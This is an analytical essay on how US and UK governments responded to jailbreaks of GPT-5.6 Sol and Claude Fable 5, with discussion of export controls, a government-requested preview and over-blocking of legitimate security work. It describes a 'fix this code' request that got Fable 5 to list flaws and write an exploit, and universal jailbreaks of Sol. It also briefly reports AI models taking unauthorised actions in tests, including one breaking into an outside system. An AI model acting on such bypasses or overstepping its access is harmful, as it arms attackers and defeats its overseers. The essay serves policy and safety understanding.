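In a hypothetical set of 100,000 requests about security, 100 come from attackers. An old system blocks 100 requests, of which 80 are from attackers and 20 are legitimate. A new system blocks 1,000, made up of the same 80 and 920 legitimate ones. The new system blocks ten times as many requests, but its recall is still 80% because it stops no more of the attackers' requests.

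A tenfold increase seems unlikely to come from better recall. The old system would have to have caught only about 8% of harmful cases, compared with about 80% now, yet OpenAI reports that its reasoning monitor performs about as well as it did for GPT-5.5. Recall could have risen that much only if most harmful requests to GPT-5.5 had never reached that monitor. OpenAI has not published a score for GPT-5.5's whole monitoring system on the same test, so this can't be ruled out.

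More likely, OpenAI now blocks many more borderline requests. Its use of "potentially harmful" and its warning that the measures may interfere with harmless use both suggest this. The change could still make attacks harder. An attacker preparing a long operation makes many borderline requests, and blocking more of them also gives OpenAI more reasons to review the account.

Even if the claim is accurate, we can infer little from it about the effect of AISI's finding. OpenAI compared Sol with earlier models, not with the version it had released to preview partners two weeks before. Some of the increase may already have been in place on 26 June, when the company said it had strengthened its protections against higher-risk activity, sensitive cyber requests and repeated misuse. It is also unclear whether AISI tested Sol with the stricter settings. If it did, those settings failed to stop AISI's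 jailbreaks. If OpenAI introduced them after AISI's last round of testing, they may have helped, but OpenAI has published no AISI test showing that they did.

### The cost to legitimate users

At the start of the preview, OpenAI warned that its stricter safeguards might occasionally block legitimate work, especially where attack and defence look alike at first, and that other requests would take longer while the system paused to check them. It hoped that feedback from its partners would help it reduce needless blocks and delays before the wider release.

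Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it was starting with conservative safeguards and would keep reducing their impact on harmless use. It may have fixed some of the problems that partners reported, but it still expected enough disruption to offer users a way around it. The preview was not an ideal test of that impact, because the few selected organisations could report blocks in their own work but were a poor guide to what millions of people would ask.

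OpenAI has not published the share of legitimate security requests that its system blocks, which is the number that would matter most here. For biology, it reports that Sol did not refuse harmless requests in 98.9% of test cases, compared with 91.7% for GPT-5.5, though that score covers only the model's own refusals, not the monitoring system. For cybersecurity, OpenAI reports how well Sol refuses forbidden requests but gives no score for harmless ones. Without that score, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the tenfold increase affected defenders.

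Professional security testers are especially likely to be flagged, because the signs OpenAI looks for in an account include repeated attempts to chain exploits together or to search for flaws on a large scale, and testers may do both every day. The company acknowledges that action against accounts is a coarse tool and that its systems may flag valuable defensive work. It directs people who do such work to Trusted Access for Cyber.

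Other users can easily resend a request to a less capable model when the safeguards block it in ChatGPT or Codex. This makes sense if the weaker model is less useful to an attacker and so needs less protection. OpenAI does not say which models it offers for this or how strict their filters are.

The weaker model may not be good enough for defenders. SEC-Bench Pro tests whether a model can demonstrate flaws in complex software, which security engineers often need to do before fixing them. OpenAI reports that Sol scored 71.2%, Terra 57.7%, Luna 48.9% and GPT-5.5 45.8%. A defender who had to switch from Sol to GPT-5.5 for this work would lose much of the benefit of the new model. The difference presumably matters less for simpler jobs, such as explaining an error message.

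Mowshowitz argued that the whole approach depends on how well the classifiers can tell defensive work from offensive work. If they are good enough, releasing Sol makes the world safer, because defenders get the help and attackers don't. The tenfold increase in blocking might mean that OpenAI had become better at recognising attackers, or that it couldn't reliably tell them from defenders and had decided to block more of both. OpenAI's promise to reduce the effect on harmless users suggests that the second explanation is at least partly true.

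There was no sign of a general loosening in the first month. On 6 August, OpenAI released updated versions of Sol and Luna for ordinary conversations in ChatGPT and said they had the same safeguards as the July models. The July versions remained in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, the company's tool for office tasks. The updated Sol's refusal score rose from 0.981 to 0.999 on cases from real use but fell from 0.998 to 0.982 on artificial ones. Those scores measure the model's training, so they don't show whether OpenAI had adjusted the filters around it. The company can change how the safety reasoner behaves without releasing a new model, and may have relaxed or tightened it since then.

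## How the limited preview worked and why it ended

OpenAI announced its stricter safeguards after American officials had spent two weeks testing GPT-5.6 and vetting its customers. The changes of 9 July could therefore be a response to those officials, to AISI or to both. AISI's results could also have helped bring about the preview or made it last longer.

### The executive order of 2 June

About three weeks before the preview, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Much of it deals with protecting government networks. Section 3, on new AI models, gives instructions to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had 60 days, until 1 August, to carry them out. It places no duty on companies.

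The agencies had to create classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would then determine which models qualified. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model under development was covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
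- work with the government to choose those partners.

Choosing partners was meant to give defenders a head start, especially those who protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump cited rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators that might need such tools.

The order's 30-day period ends when the first trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no time limit on the stage between their access and public release. Many news reports instead described the 30 days as a review before public release. The 13-day preview falls in the stage with no time limit, so Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* was comparing two different periods when it noted that OpenAI would not have to wait the full 30 days. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days for the government's review.

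Trump also specified that section 3 did not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. But section 5 preserved agencies' existing legal powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them, export controls, against Anthropic. When officials later made their request to OpenAI, the company had already seen that the government could act against a developer without any framework.

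| | The order | The GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Framework due by 1 August | Began on 26 June, before the framework existed |
| Models affected | Those the NSA's director designates after classified tests | GPT-5.6, because officials asked |
| Choice of early partners | Developer and government together | OpenAI proposed names and officials responded |
| Release to everyone else | No government approval required | OpenAI held it back at the government's request |

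The last row shows where the preview went furthest beyond the order. The framework was meant to give the government and selected defenders early access to a model, but for GPT-5.6, officials also asked OpenAI to withhold the model from everyone else for the time being. Quartz (2026) similarly observed that a voluntary scheme had produced a government-curated list of customers with access.

### From the request to the first customers

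OpenAI was discussing the release with the administration before Anthropic withdrew its models on 12 June, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Officials had already been able to see what GPT-5.6 could do. Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit the launch: the Office of the National Cyber Director, under Sean Cairncross, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

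On Wednesday 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the government had asked for this, The Information reported. Altman also spoke that day to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Axios reported that Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, while Tom's Hardware reported that he called to warn Altman against a public release without the agencies' prior approval. If the second account is right, the government did more than make a request.

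In a follow-up memo to staff on Thursday, Altman said the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a wider release a "couple of weeks later" if all went well. The preview opened on Friday.

OpenAI's public announcement used milder words, describing the partners as organisations "whose participation has been shared with the government". The company told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it shared names and the government gave feedback. Telling officials about a customer, hearing their comments and waiting for their approval are different arrangements. Altman's version is probably closest to the practice, because his memo went to the people who would have to follow the rule and OpenAI also told the two reporters that the government had approved the first customers. OpenAI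 has not said whether officials turned anyone down.

ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that about 20 customers had approval at the start and that OpenAI named none of them. Partners used the model through Codex or OpenAI's API, which lets other companies connect their software to its models. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that they could also use it through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for running AI models. OpenAI's customer help page, *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, says that ChatGPT users had no access. The figure of 20 covers only the first days. OpenAI expected to add customers the following week, and on 7 July it said that it was expanding the preview globally, but it gave no final number.

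Some partners may not have needed a jailbreak to get sensitive help. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, approved organisations could also use versions of the models with relaxed safeguards.

 

The main protection against misuse by those customers was that OpenAI and the government knew who they were. A universal jailbreak is most useful to a stranger with an ordinary account, and the preview had no such users. AISI's finding was therefore far more relevant to the risk of ending the preview than to the risk of running it.

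### The reasons for the request and the objections to it

The government did not publish its reasons. On 26 June the White House said only that it was continuing to work with leading AI companies. The reported reasons come from unnamed sources and mostly concern the model's abilities. Axios' source said officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 was "Mythos-like", a comparison with the Anthropic model whose skill at finding software flaws had alarmed Washington in the spring. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relayed a related reason from The Information, which was that a staggered release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals or hostile governments got the model.

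Axios' source also said the administration wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards for models this powerful. AISI was testing whether safeguards were adequate, but the source didn't mention AISI or any jailbreak of GPT-5.6, and described the treatment as normal for models of this calibre.

OpenAI said it chose a phased release partly because benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. So the company may have wanted some caution anyway, though Altman told staff that the limited preview was the government's idea.

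OpenAI accepted the arrangement as the quickest route to a broad release, but objected to such government control of access becoming the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and cyber defenders. Some of Trump's allies agreed. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, warned that restricting access would undercut the administration's strategy of winning the AI race through innovation.

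Other critics objected less to the delay than to the lack of rules. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an "informal" licensing system with no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Without published criteria or a right of appeal, officials could favour one company over another, and the losing company would have no legal remedy.

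OpenAI's point about defenders is serious, since security teams outside the first 20 customers had to keep using a weaker model. But the delay also kept Sol from attackers, and the value of the delay depended on how well the safeguards would have stopped them. AISI's results were the best available evidence on this, and they favoured waiting. Sacks and the others arguing in public did not yet know about the results.

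### Who ended the preview

On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. OpenAI announced late that night that GPT-5.6 would come out on Thursday. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the decision followed more meetings and further tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions.

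A White House official disputed that companies need government permission to release their models. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release them and that any tests or meetings were voluntary. OpenAI, however, said it had received a green light from US government leadership, Smillie (2026) reported on the day of the release in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*

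Both statements can be true. The order created no licence, so the government had none to grant. The official's statement is accurate on that point, but it leaves out that OpenAI, which wanted a broad release, had held the model back for two weeks at the government's request and released it after officials indicated that they were satisfied.

It is less clear which official or agency gave the signal. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* credited the Commerce Department, but relied on the Axios report. In an interview transcribed by CNBC (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had worked with Lutnick, Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, but did not say who had made the final decision. The involvement of three senior officials from different parts of the government suggests a joint decision, or at least that several people could have objected.

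CAISI's results are not public either. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 included sections on CAISI's biology and cybersecurity tests. The cybersecurity and safeguards sections of the GPT-5.6 release card contain nothing from CAISI, although CAISI had just carried out the pre-launch tests.

A change of policy in Washington probably explains the gap. In June, Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on leading models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Gizmodo identified Cairncross, whose office had asked for the preview, as one of the officials who gave the orders. The public has to rely on the participants' own descriptions of the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether CAISI attacked the safeguards, as AISI did, or only measured what Sol could do.

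### Whether approval came with conditions

Altman's CNBC interview is the best evidence that the government's review changed the product. When the interviewer asked whether the process had led OpenAI to introduce new safeguards, Altman replied, "Yes, of course." He said officials would test the model and find things, and OpenAI sometimes agreed there was a problem and fixed it, and sometimes defended what the model had done as good behaviour. He said the company "made many changes through the process" but did not describe any of them.

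This sounds more like a negotiation than a list of demands, since OpenAI could apparently disagree with a finding and still get its release. But officials might have insisted on a few changes and let others go. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that a letter from Lutnick recorded what Anthropic had agreed to do. No such letter to OpenAI has become public.

Altman's answer also makes it harder to credit AISI with the stricter filters. On the same day, OpenAI's release card said the company had improved the system in response to AISI's reports, while Altman said on television that it had done so in response to the US government's tests. Both accounts are probably right, and they may partly describe the same repairs, because two teams attacking one system can easily find the same weakness. But OpenAI has never said which changes followed from whose findings, so the tenfold increase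 in blocking could have come from either team's findings or from the company's own caution.

### Whether AISI's finding affected the preview

AISI's results could have contributed to the request only if American officials had heard of them by 24 June, when Altman told staff about the preview. They may have, because OpenAI was already briefing the administration. The company's private testers had also been attacking the safeguards since 3 June, so there was a version AISI could have attacked too. No public evidence shows that officials had heard of the results by then. They reportedly feared a model with Mythos-like abilities, which gave them reason to ask for a delay whether or not anyone had broken its safeguards.

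There is no sign that the finding prolonged the preview. Altman had hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks after the launch, and it came after 13 days. OpenAI had also told Roytburg and Nolan that human testers would spend two more weeks attacking the safeguards before the wider release, which also fits the release date. But if AISI reported its first jailbreaks before 25 June, Altman may already have allowed time for repairs, and a better result might have shortened the wait.

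The on-time release is evidence against the possibility that US officials learned of AISI's results during the preview and were alarmed enough to demand more time. Either they didn't know, or they knew and accepted OpenAI's repairs and stricter filters as sufficient. In the second case, the finding would have been an important part of the negotiations even though it didn't delay the release. OpenAI's experts were in Washington to answer questions about the model, and officials would probably have asked whether anyone had broken its safeguards, but this is a guess. OpenAI's release card does not mention sharing AISI's results with American officials, and Altman did not mention AISI to CNBC.

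The preview may instead have affected the finding. OpenAI said on 26 June that outside experts would continue attacking the safeguards during the preview. If AISI was among them, the government's request gave it up to 13 more days to find jailbreaks, and gave OpenAI the same time to fix them before the public could use the model. Without the preview, OpenAI might have released Sol with weaker safeguards and had less to disclose about them.

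A few records would settle most of this:

| Question | Record that would answer it | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Did US officials know of AISI's results, and when? | AISI's dated reports and any messages passing them on | AISI, OpenAI, US agencies |
| Did the results help to prompt the request? | The request and the notes behind it | The two White House offices |
| Were stricter filters a condition of release? | Correspondence from 26 June to 7 July | OpenAI, Commerce Department |
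| Whose findings led to which changes? | A dated log of changes to the safeguards | OpenAI |
| Did CAISI find similar jailbreaks? | Its test report | Commerce Department |

The American records are unlikely to appear soon. In August the White House decided not to publish even the finished framework for reviewing new models (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026; Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). AISI and OpenAI could answer part of the question by publishing the dates of AISI's rounds. If the first round began after 24 June, the finding cannot have prompted the request. If AISI broke the safeguards again after 7 July, the officials gave their approval without knowing about that failure.

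## How governments treated GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary who spoke to Altman about GPT-5.6, had signed an order against Anthropic two weeks before the preview began. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's new public model. AISI's bypasses of Sol's safeguards unlocked much more than the Amazon researchers' had, but no public order followed their disclosure. The press began asking why on 10 July.

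### The bypass of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. An attacker who removed all of Fable 5's safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5.

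According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company prepared for such attackers by doubling the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch. It also set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from dangerous material. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None of them had found a universal jailbreak by 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

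Amazon's researchers found something narrower. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Kahn (2026) reported that the technique was essentially three words, "fix this code". A model has to find what is wrong with a program before it can repair it, so a request for a repair can also produce a list of weaknesses.

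Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but denied that it mattered much. The company gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit. If these results are right, an attacker gained nothing from Fable 5 that other models couldn't already provide.

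The company had an interest in saying this, but some independent specialists agreed. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, examined Amazon's finding and thought the jailbreak was easy to perform, but still argued that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. On 15 June, Moussouris and dozens of other security experts signed an open letter asking the administration to "Free Fable". CyberScoop reported that the signatories thought models of this class were good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely good compared with others they used every day.

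Anthropic's comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, which were relatively simple. The government could reasonably have worried that the same three words might produce more dangerous results on harder software, where Fable's greater ability would matter. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it did not publish tests on harder targets.

### The order of 12 June

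The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch. It required the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model but gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that it had to work out which report had prompted the order.

Several weeks later, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave the department's own account to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. S&P Global (2026) reported the testimony on 17 July. A member of Congress asked about a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation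 of the risks of spreading the model. Asked who had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing body.

That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI already thought so on 12 June, its work gave Lutnick little reason to act. CAISI may have formed this opinion only afterwards, or it may have been worried about the model's capabilities rather than the strength of its safeguards. It has published nothing that shows which is true.

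Kessler also confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review, and said none was necessary. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve a letter that creates a new licence requirement. By contrast, Lutnick reportedly wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve GPT-5.6.

### How an export rule removed a model from the American market

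Export controls restrict what American companies may send abroad. BIS can apply them to one company through an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Anthropic needed a licence before exporting Mythos 5 or Fable 5 or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to providing access to them.

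The effect inside the United States came from a rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national there, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country.

Suppose an engineer visiting Chicago from India shares a company account with an American colleague. Under the order, the American may use Fable 5, but Anthropic needs a licence before the visitor can. Anthropic receives only the account's messages and can't tell from them who typed each one. It had no reliable way to check nationality as people used the model, and the order took effect at once, so it switched off both models for everybody.

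Commerce had therefore not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans, although its order predictably had that result. A company that already verified its users' citizenship could have kept serving Americans under the same order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told developers to consider whether they needed such controls.

The legal basis for any of this is doubtful. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* identifies the two provisions cited in the letter: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on military intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this regulation concerns users from a defined set of countries, including Russia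 and China, whereas the order covered foreigners from every country. The letter also did not explain how Fable 5 would be useful to a foreign intelligence service.

The essay's main objection is that using a model may not count as receiving it. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. A Fable 5 user sends text and gets text back, but doesn't see the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

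The government would most likely reply by pointing to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can transfer some of a model's abilities without anyone seeing the weights. In June, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's capabilities through almost 29 million exchanges, the Center for AI Safety reported. The essay responds that a skilled programmer can also partly reconstruct the source code of ordinary software from the finished product, yet giving that product to a foreigner is not a deemed export.

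This comparison is less convincing if distillation is much easier than reconstructing source code. But distillation has another weakness as a defence of this order, because a foreign laboratory doesn't need a jailbreak to do it. The laboratory can train on Fable's answers to permitted questions. If distillation was the reason for the order, Amazon's discovery and the repair that preceded Fable's return were largely irrelevant.

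The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a theory that would fit a jailbreak better, in which a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop another item on the control list. Commerce could then object to the dangerous answers themselves. However, the letter restricted the two models by name and did not mention particular outputs.

In a letter dated 18 June, members of the House told Commerce Secretary Lutnick that the action appeared to be a significant new use of export powers, with consequences for the whole American AI industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June, a company called Legion Legaltech sued the government, arguing, among other things, that access to a model is not a release under the Act or the regulations.

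### What Anthropic changed and how the controls ended

Commerce lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, or to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic itself. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Commerce had weighed "diversion risks", meaning the risk of a model reaching the wrong people, and found the safeguards appropriate. According to Tech Policy Press, the list included major American firms and government agencies. Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions.

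Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. Commerce knew who would be using Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 was meant for anyone with an account. OpenAI opened its preview on the day Mythos 5 returned. For the next few days, both companies offered their strongest models only to organisations that officials had vetted, Anthropic because of a legal order and OpenAI in response to a request.

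To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, a problem OpenAI also reported when it tightened Sol's filters.

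On 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day and said it was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. A week later a White House official told Axios that companies need no permission to release a model.

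Anthropic also made promises about future models. It said it would:

- give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during the tests;
- tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it built in response;
- set aside computing power for government testing and joint research;
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

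Some of this continued earlier cooperation. Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, collaborate on later releases and report malicious activity.

Commerce let Fable 5 return after Anthropic fixed one bypass and promised closer cooperation. It didn't require proof that no other bypass existed, which Anthropic thinks is probably impossible for any model.

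### What governments did after the disclosure about Sol

As of early December 2026, a few general web and news searches had found no export control, formal order or public statement by the American or British government in response to AISI's finding. The searches did not cover BIS publications, the Federal Register, the British government's website or the records of Parliament, so those sources could contain a statement that the press overlooked.

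Commerce could also have sent OpenAI an "is informed" letter without the public knowing, since these letters are confidential. Anthropic's became public because the company announced it the same day and Bloomberg published the text four days later. But OpenAI could hardly have hidden an order as broad as Anthropic's, because it would have had to withdraw Sol or start checking its users' nationality. Instead, it released an updated Sol in ChatGPT on 6 August. A narrower restriction, perhaps on a few named foreign customers, would be much easier to keep secret.

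Accounts of what American officials said also give no sign of action against GPT-5.6. OpenAI said at the launch that the government had raised no objections, according to AInauten's *OpenAI launches new system the Trump administration initially put on a leash* (2026). Kessler's appearance before Congress, reported eight days after the disclosure, was an obvious occasion to discuss it, but S&P Global's account covers the Anthropic order at length and mentions no action on GPT-5.6. Kessler did warn that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path laid out in the June executive order.

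In August some members of Congress pushed for an "AI Kill Switch" bill after a different set of events alarmed them. Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) links the effort to security incidents involving several AI companies' systems, such as a Meta model that broke into an outside system during a test.

Britain could do less, because AISI has no power to restrict a model. AISI had tested both Fable 5 and Sol before launch, and both went on sale in Britain. British users lost Fable 5 in June because of the American order. AISI spoke publicly about Sol and Mythos 5 in August, but The Jerusalem Post's *UK AI Security Institute catches OpenAI, Anthropic breaches in model tests* shows that the statement concerned unauthorised actions by the models during tests, not the jailbreaks.

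### The two cases compared

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the bypass | Amazon researchers | AISI |
| Their access | Not disclosed; the technique was an ordinary request | Grey-box |
| What it unlocked | Finding simple flaws, plus one exploit | Many kinds of request, including long agentic tasks |
| What the public saw | Anthropic's description and its comparison with other models; an outside expert's assessment | One paragraph in OpenAI's release card |
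| Reported repair | Blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | OpenAI "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the jailbreaks; no figure |
| When the US government stepped in | 12 June, three days after public release | By 24 June, before public release |
| Legal means | Licence requirement under export rules | None; a request |
| What ended the restriction | Commerce's letters of 26 and 30 June, after a new classifier and CAISI tests | A signal from officials by 7 July, after CAISI tests |
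| Known US action after the bypass became public | The controls stayed until 30 June | None |

The practical effects were more alike than the legal ones. Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks, and OpenAI kept Sol from the general public for 13 days. Anthropic probably suffered more, because it had to take a working product away from customers without warning, while OpenAI's delay came before Sol had any customers.

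### The charge of inconsistent treatment

On 10 July, the day after Sol's general release, Fortune published an article by Emily Forlini and Jeremy Kahn with a headline stating that OpenAI's latest model probably had weaknesses similar to the one that had led to export controls on Fable 5. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the security-research group disclose.io, the article presented AISI's finding as arguably worse than the Fable 5 weakness. AISI's jailbreaks were universal and helped with autonomous work on exploits, whereas Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 had only identified vulnerabilities.

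The article also drew on outside experts. Performance Golf's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol may have security flaws similar to Anthropic's Fable model* (2026), an AI-generated summary that appears to be based on the article, does not name them. It says they argued that OpenAI needed to patch the jailbreaks AISI had reported, but that doing so would not fix undiscovered ones. Later that month, Callahan described a "policy asymmetry" between the two cases.

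The comparison in *Policy Pulse* slightly understates what happened with Fable 5, which wrote one working demonstration of an exploit. The bulletin also describes the episodes as two "export sagas", though Commerce never placed GPT-5.6 under export controls. Neither error affects the main point that, all else being equal, a jailbreak that works across many forbidden requests is more serious than one that gets a model to do a routine security task.

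People were complaining about unequal treatment before anyone outside OpenAI and its testers knew about Sol's jailbreaks. CyberScoop reported in June that Commerce's order left out an OpenAI product with similar abilities. About a week later, Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) pointed to a new version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had just released to security companies and researchers. The new version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5.

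GPT-5.5 is an even closer comparison. Digital Watch reported that AISI had found a universal jailbreak in it that spring, and it was on public sale when Commerce acted against Fable 5 in June over a narrow jailbreak. Even allowing for OpenAI's later repairs, Commerce cannot have been following a general rule that a jailbreak of a capable model leads to export controls.

### Which replies hold

One defence of the government is that AISI had grey-box access, so the hours it needed are a poor guide to how soon a criminal would succeed. Amazon's technique, by contrast, was a request that any programmer might type by accident. The defence is right on this point, and it gives Commerce a better case than the press acknowledged.

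Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale scores how far a jailbreak goes beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The first two criteria measure what an attacker gains, and the last two measure how easily the jailbreak becomes a real problem.

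Fable 5's bypass would score high on ease and, if Anthropic's tests are right, low on what the attacker gains. Sol's jailbreaks would score high on the number of tasks and probably low on ease of discovery, since specialists with inside information developed them and nobody has published the method. OpenAI has not released enough detail to judge how much effort it takes to use one. A government might reasonably have worried more about Fable 5 if it cared mainly about what amateurs could do the next day, but it should have worried more about Sol if it cared about serious attackers.

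Anthropic's scale may favor the company because it gives so much weight to whether weaker models can do the same thing, and Anthropic published it while explaining why the jailbreak of its own model was minor. Still, the distinction is sensible, and no government has published a better one.

AISI's access explains the difference in breadth less well. AISI also tested Fable 5, and Anthropic says that neither AISI nor anyone else found a universal jailbreak in that model. This is probably the strongest evidence for the charge, though it comes from two companies describing their own products. Neither company says whether AISI spent as long on both models or could see as much of their safeguards.

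Another defence is that OpenAI had dealt with the reported jailbreaks before the public could use Sol. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* makes a similar point, writing that OpenAI said it had addressed them before release. The timing matters because on 12 June Amazon's technique still worked on a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, whereas by 9 July OpenAI had at least tried to fix what AISI had found.

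But OpenAI's wording is weaker than the newsletter's, and the company gave no success rate for its repairs. Anthropic gave one and said that CAISI had tested the repaired system. Commerce appears to have accepted the repair of a known bypass for both models, so its decisions to allow their release were fairly consistent, though the evidence that the repair had worked was better for Fable 5.

The government's defenders can also point out that GPT-5.6 had already been through a review, so restricting it right after launch would have reversed a decision officials had just made. No one has disclosed a similar clearance for Fable 5. The US government helped test that model's safeguards by attacking them before launch, but Anthropic does not claim that officials approved the release.

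The government formally treated the companies differently because OpenAI waited when officials asked, while Anthropic's model was already on sale. Commerce therefore did not need a legal order for OpenAI, but an export rule was its quickest way to stop Anthropic's model. Anthropic's two statements mention no earlier request to hold Fable 5 back, so the difference does not necessarily mean that Anthropic was less cooperative.

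The review resolves the safety concern only if the reviewers had seen AISI's results, and it is unknown whether they had. If they hadn't, OpenAI's disclosure on 9 July gave them a reason to review the model again, but there is no public sign that they did.

Another possible defence is that Mythos 5, the model behind Fable's safeguards, was more dangerous than Sol. Anthropic says Mythos 5 was the best model in the world at exploiting software. The available scores suggest a small gap at most. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.6% of CyberGym's tasks, almost the same share as Mythos 5. However, the companies may have run the benchmark differently, and it covers only part of what an attacker does.

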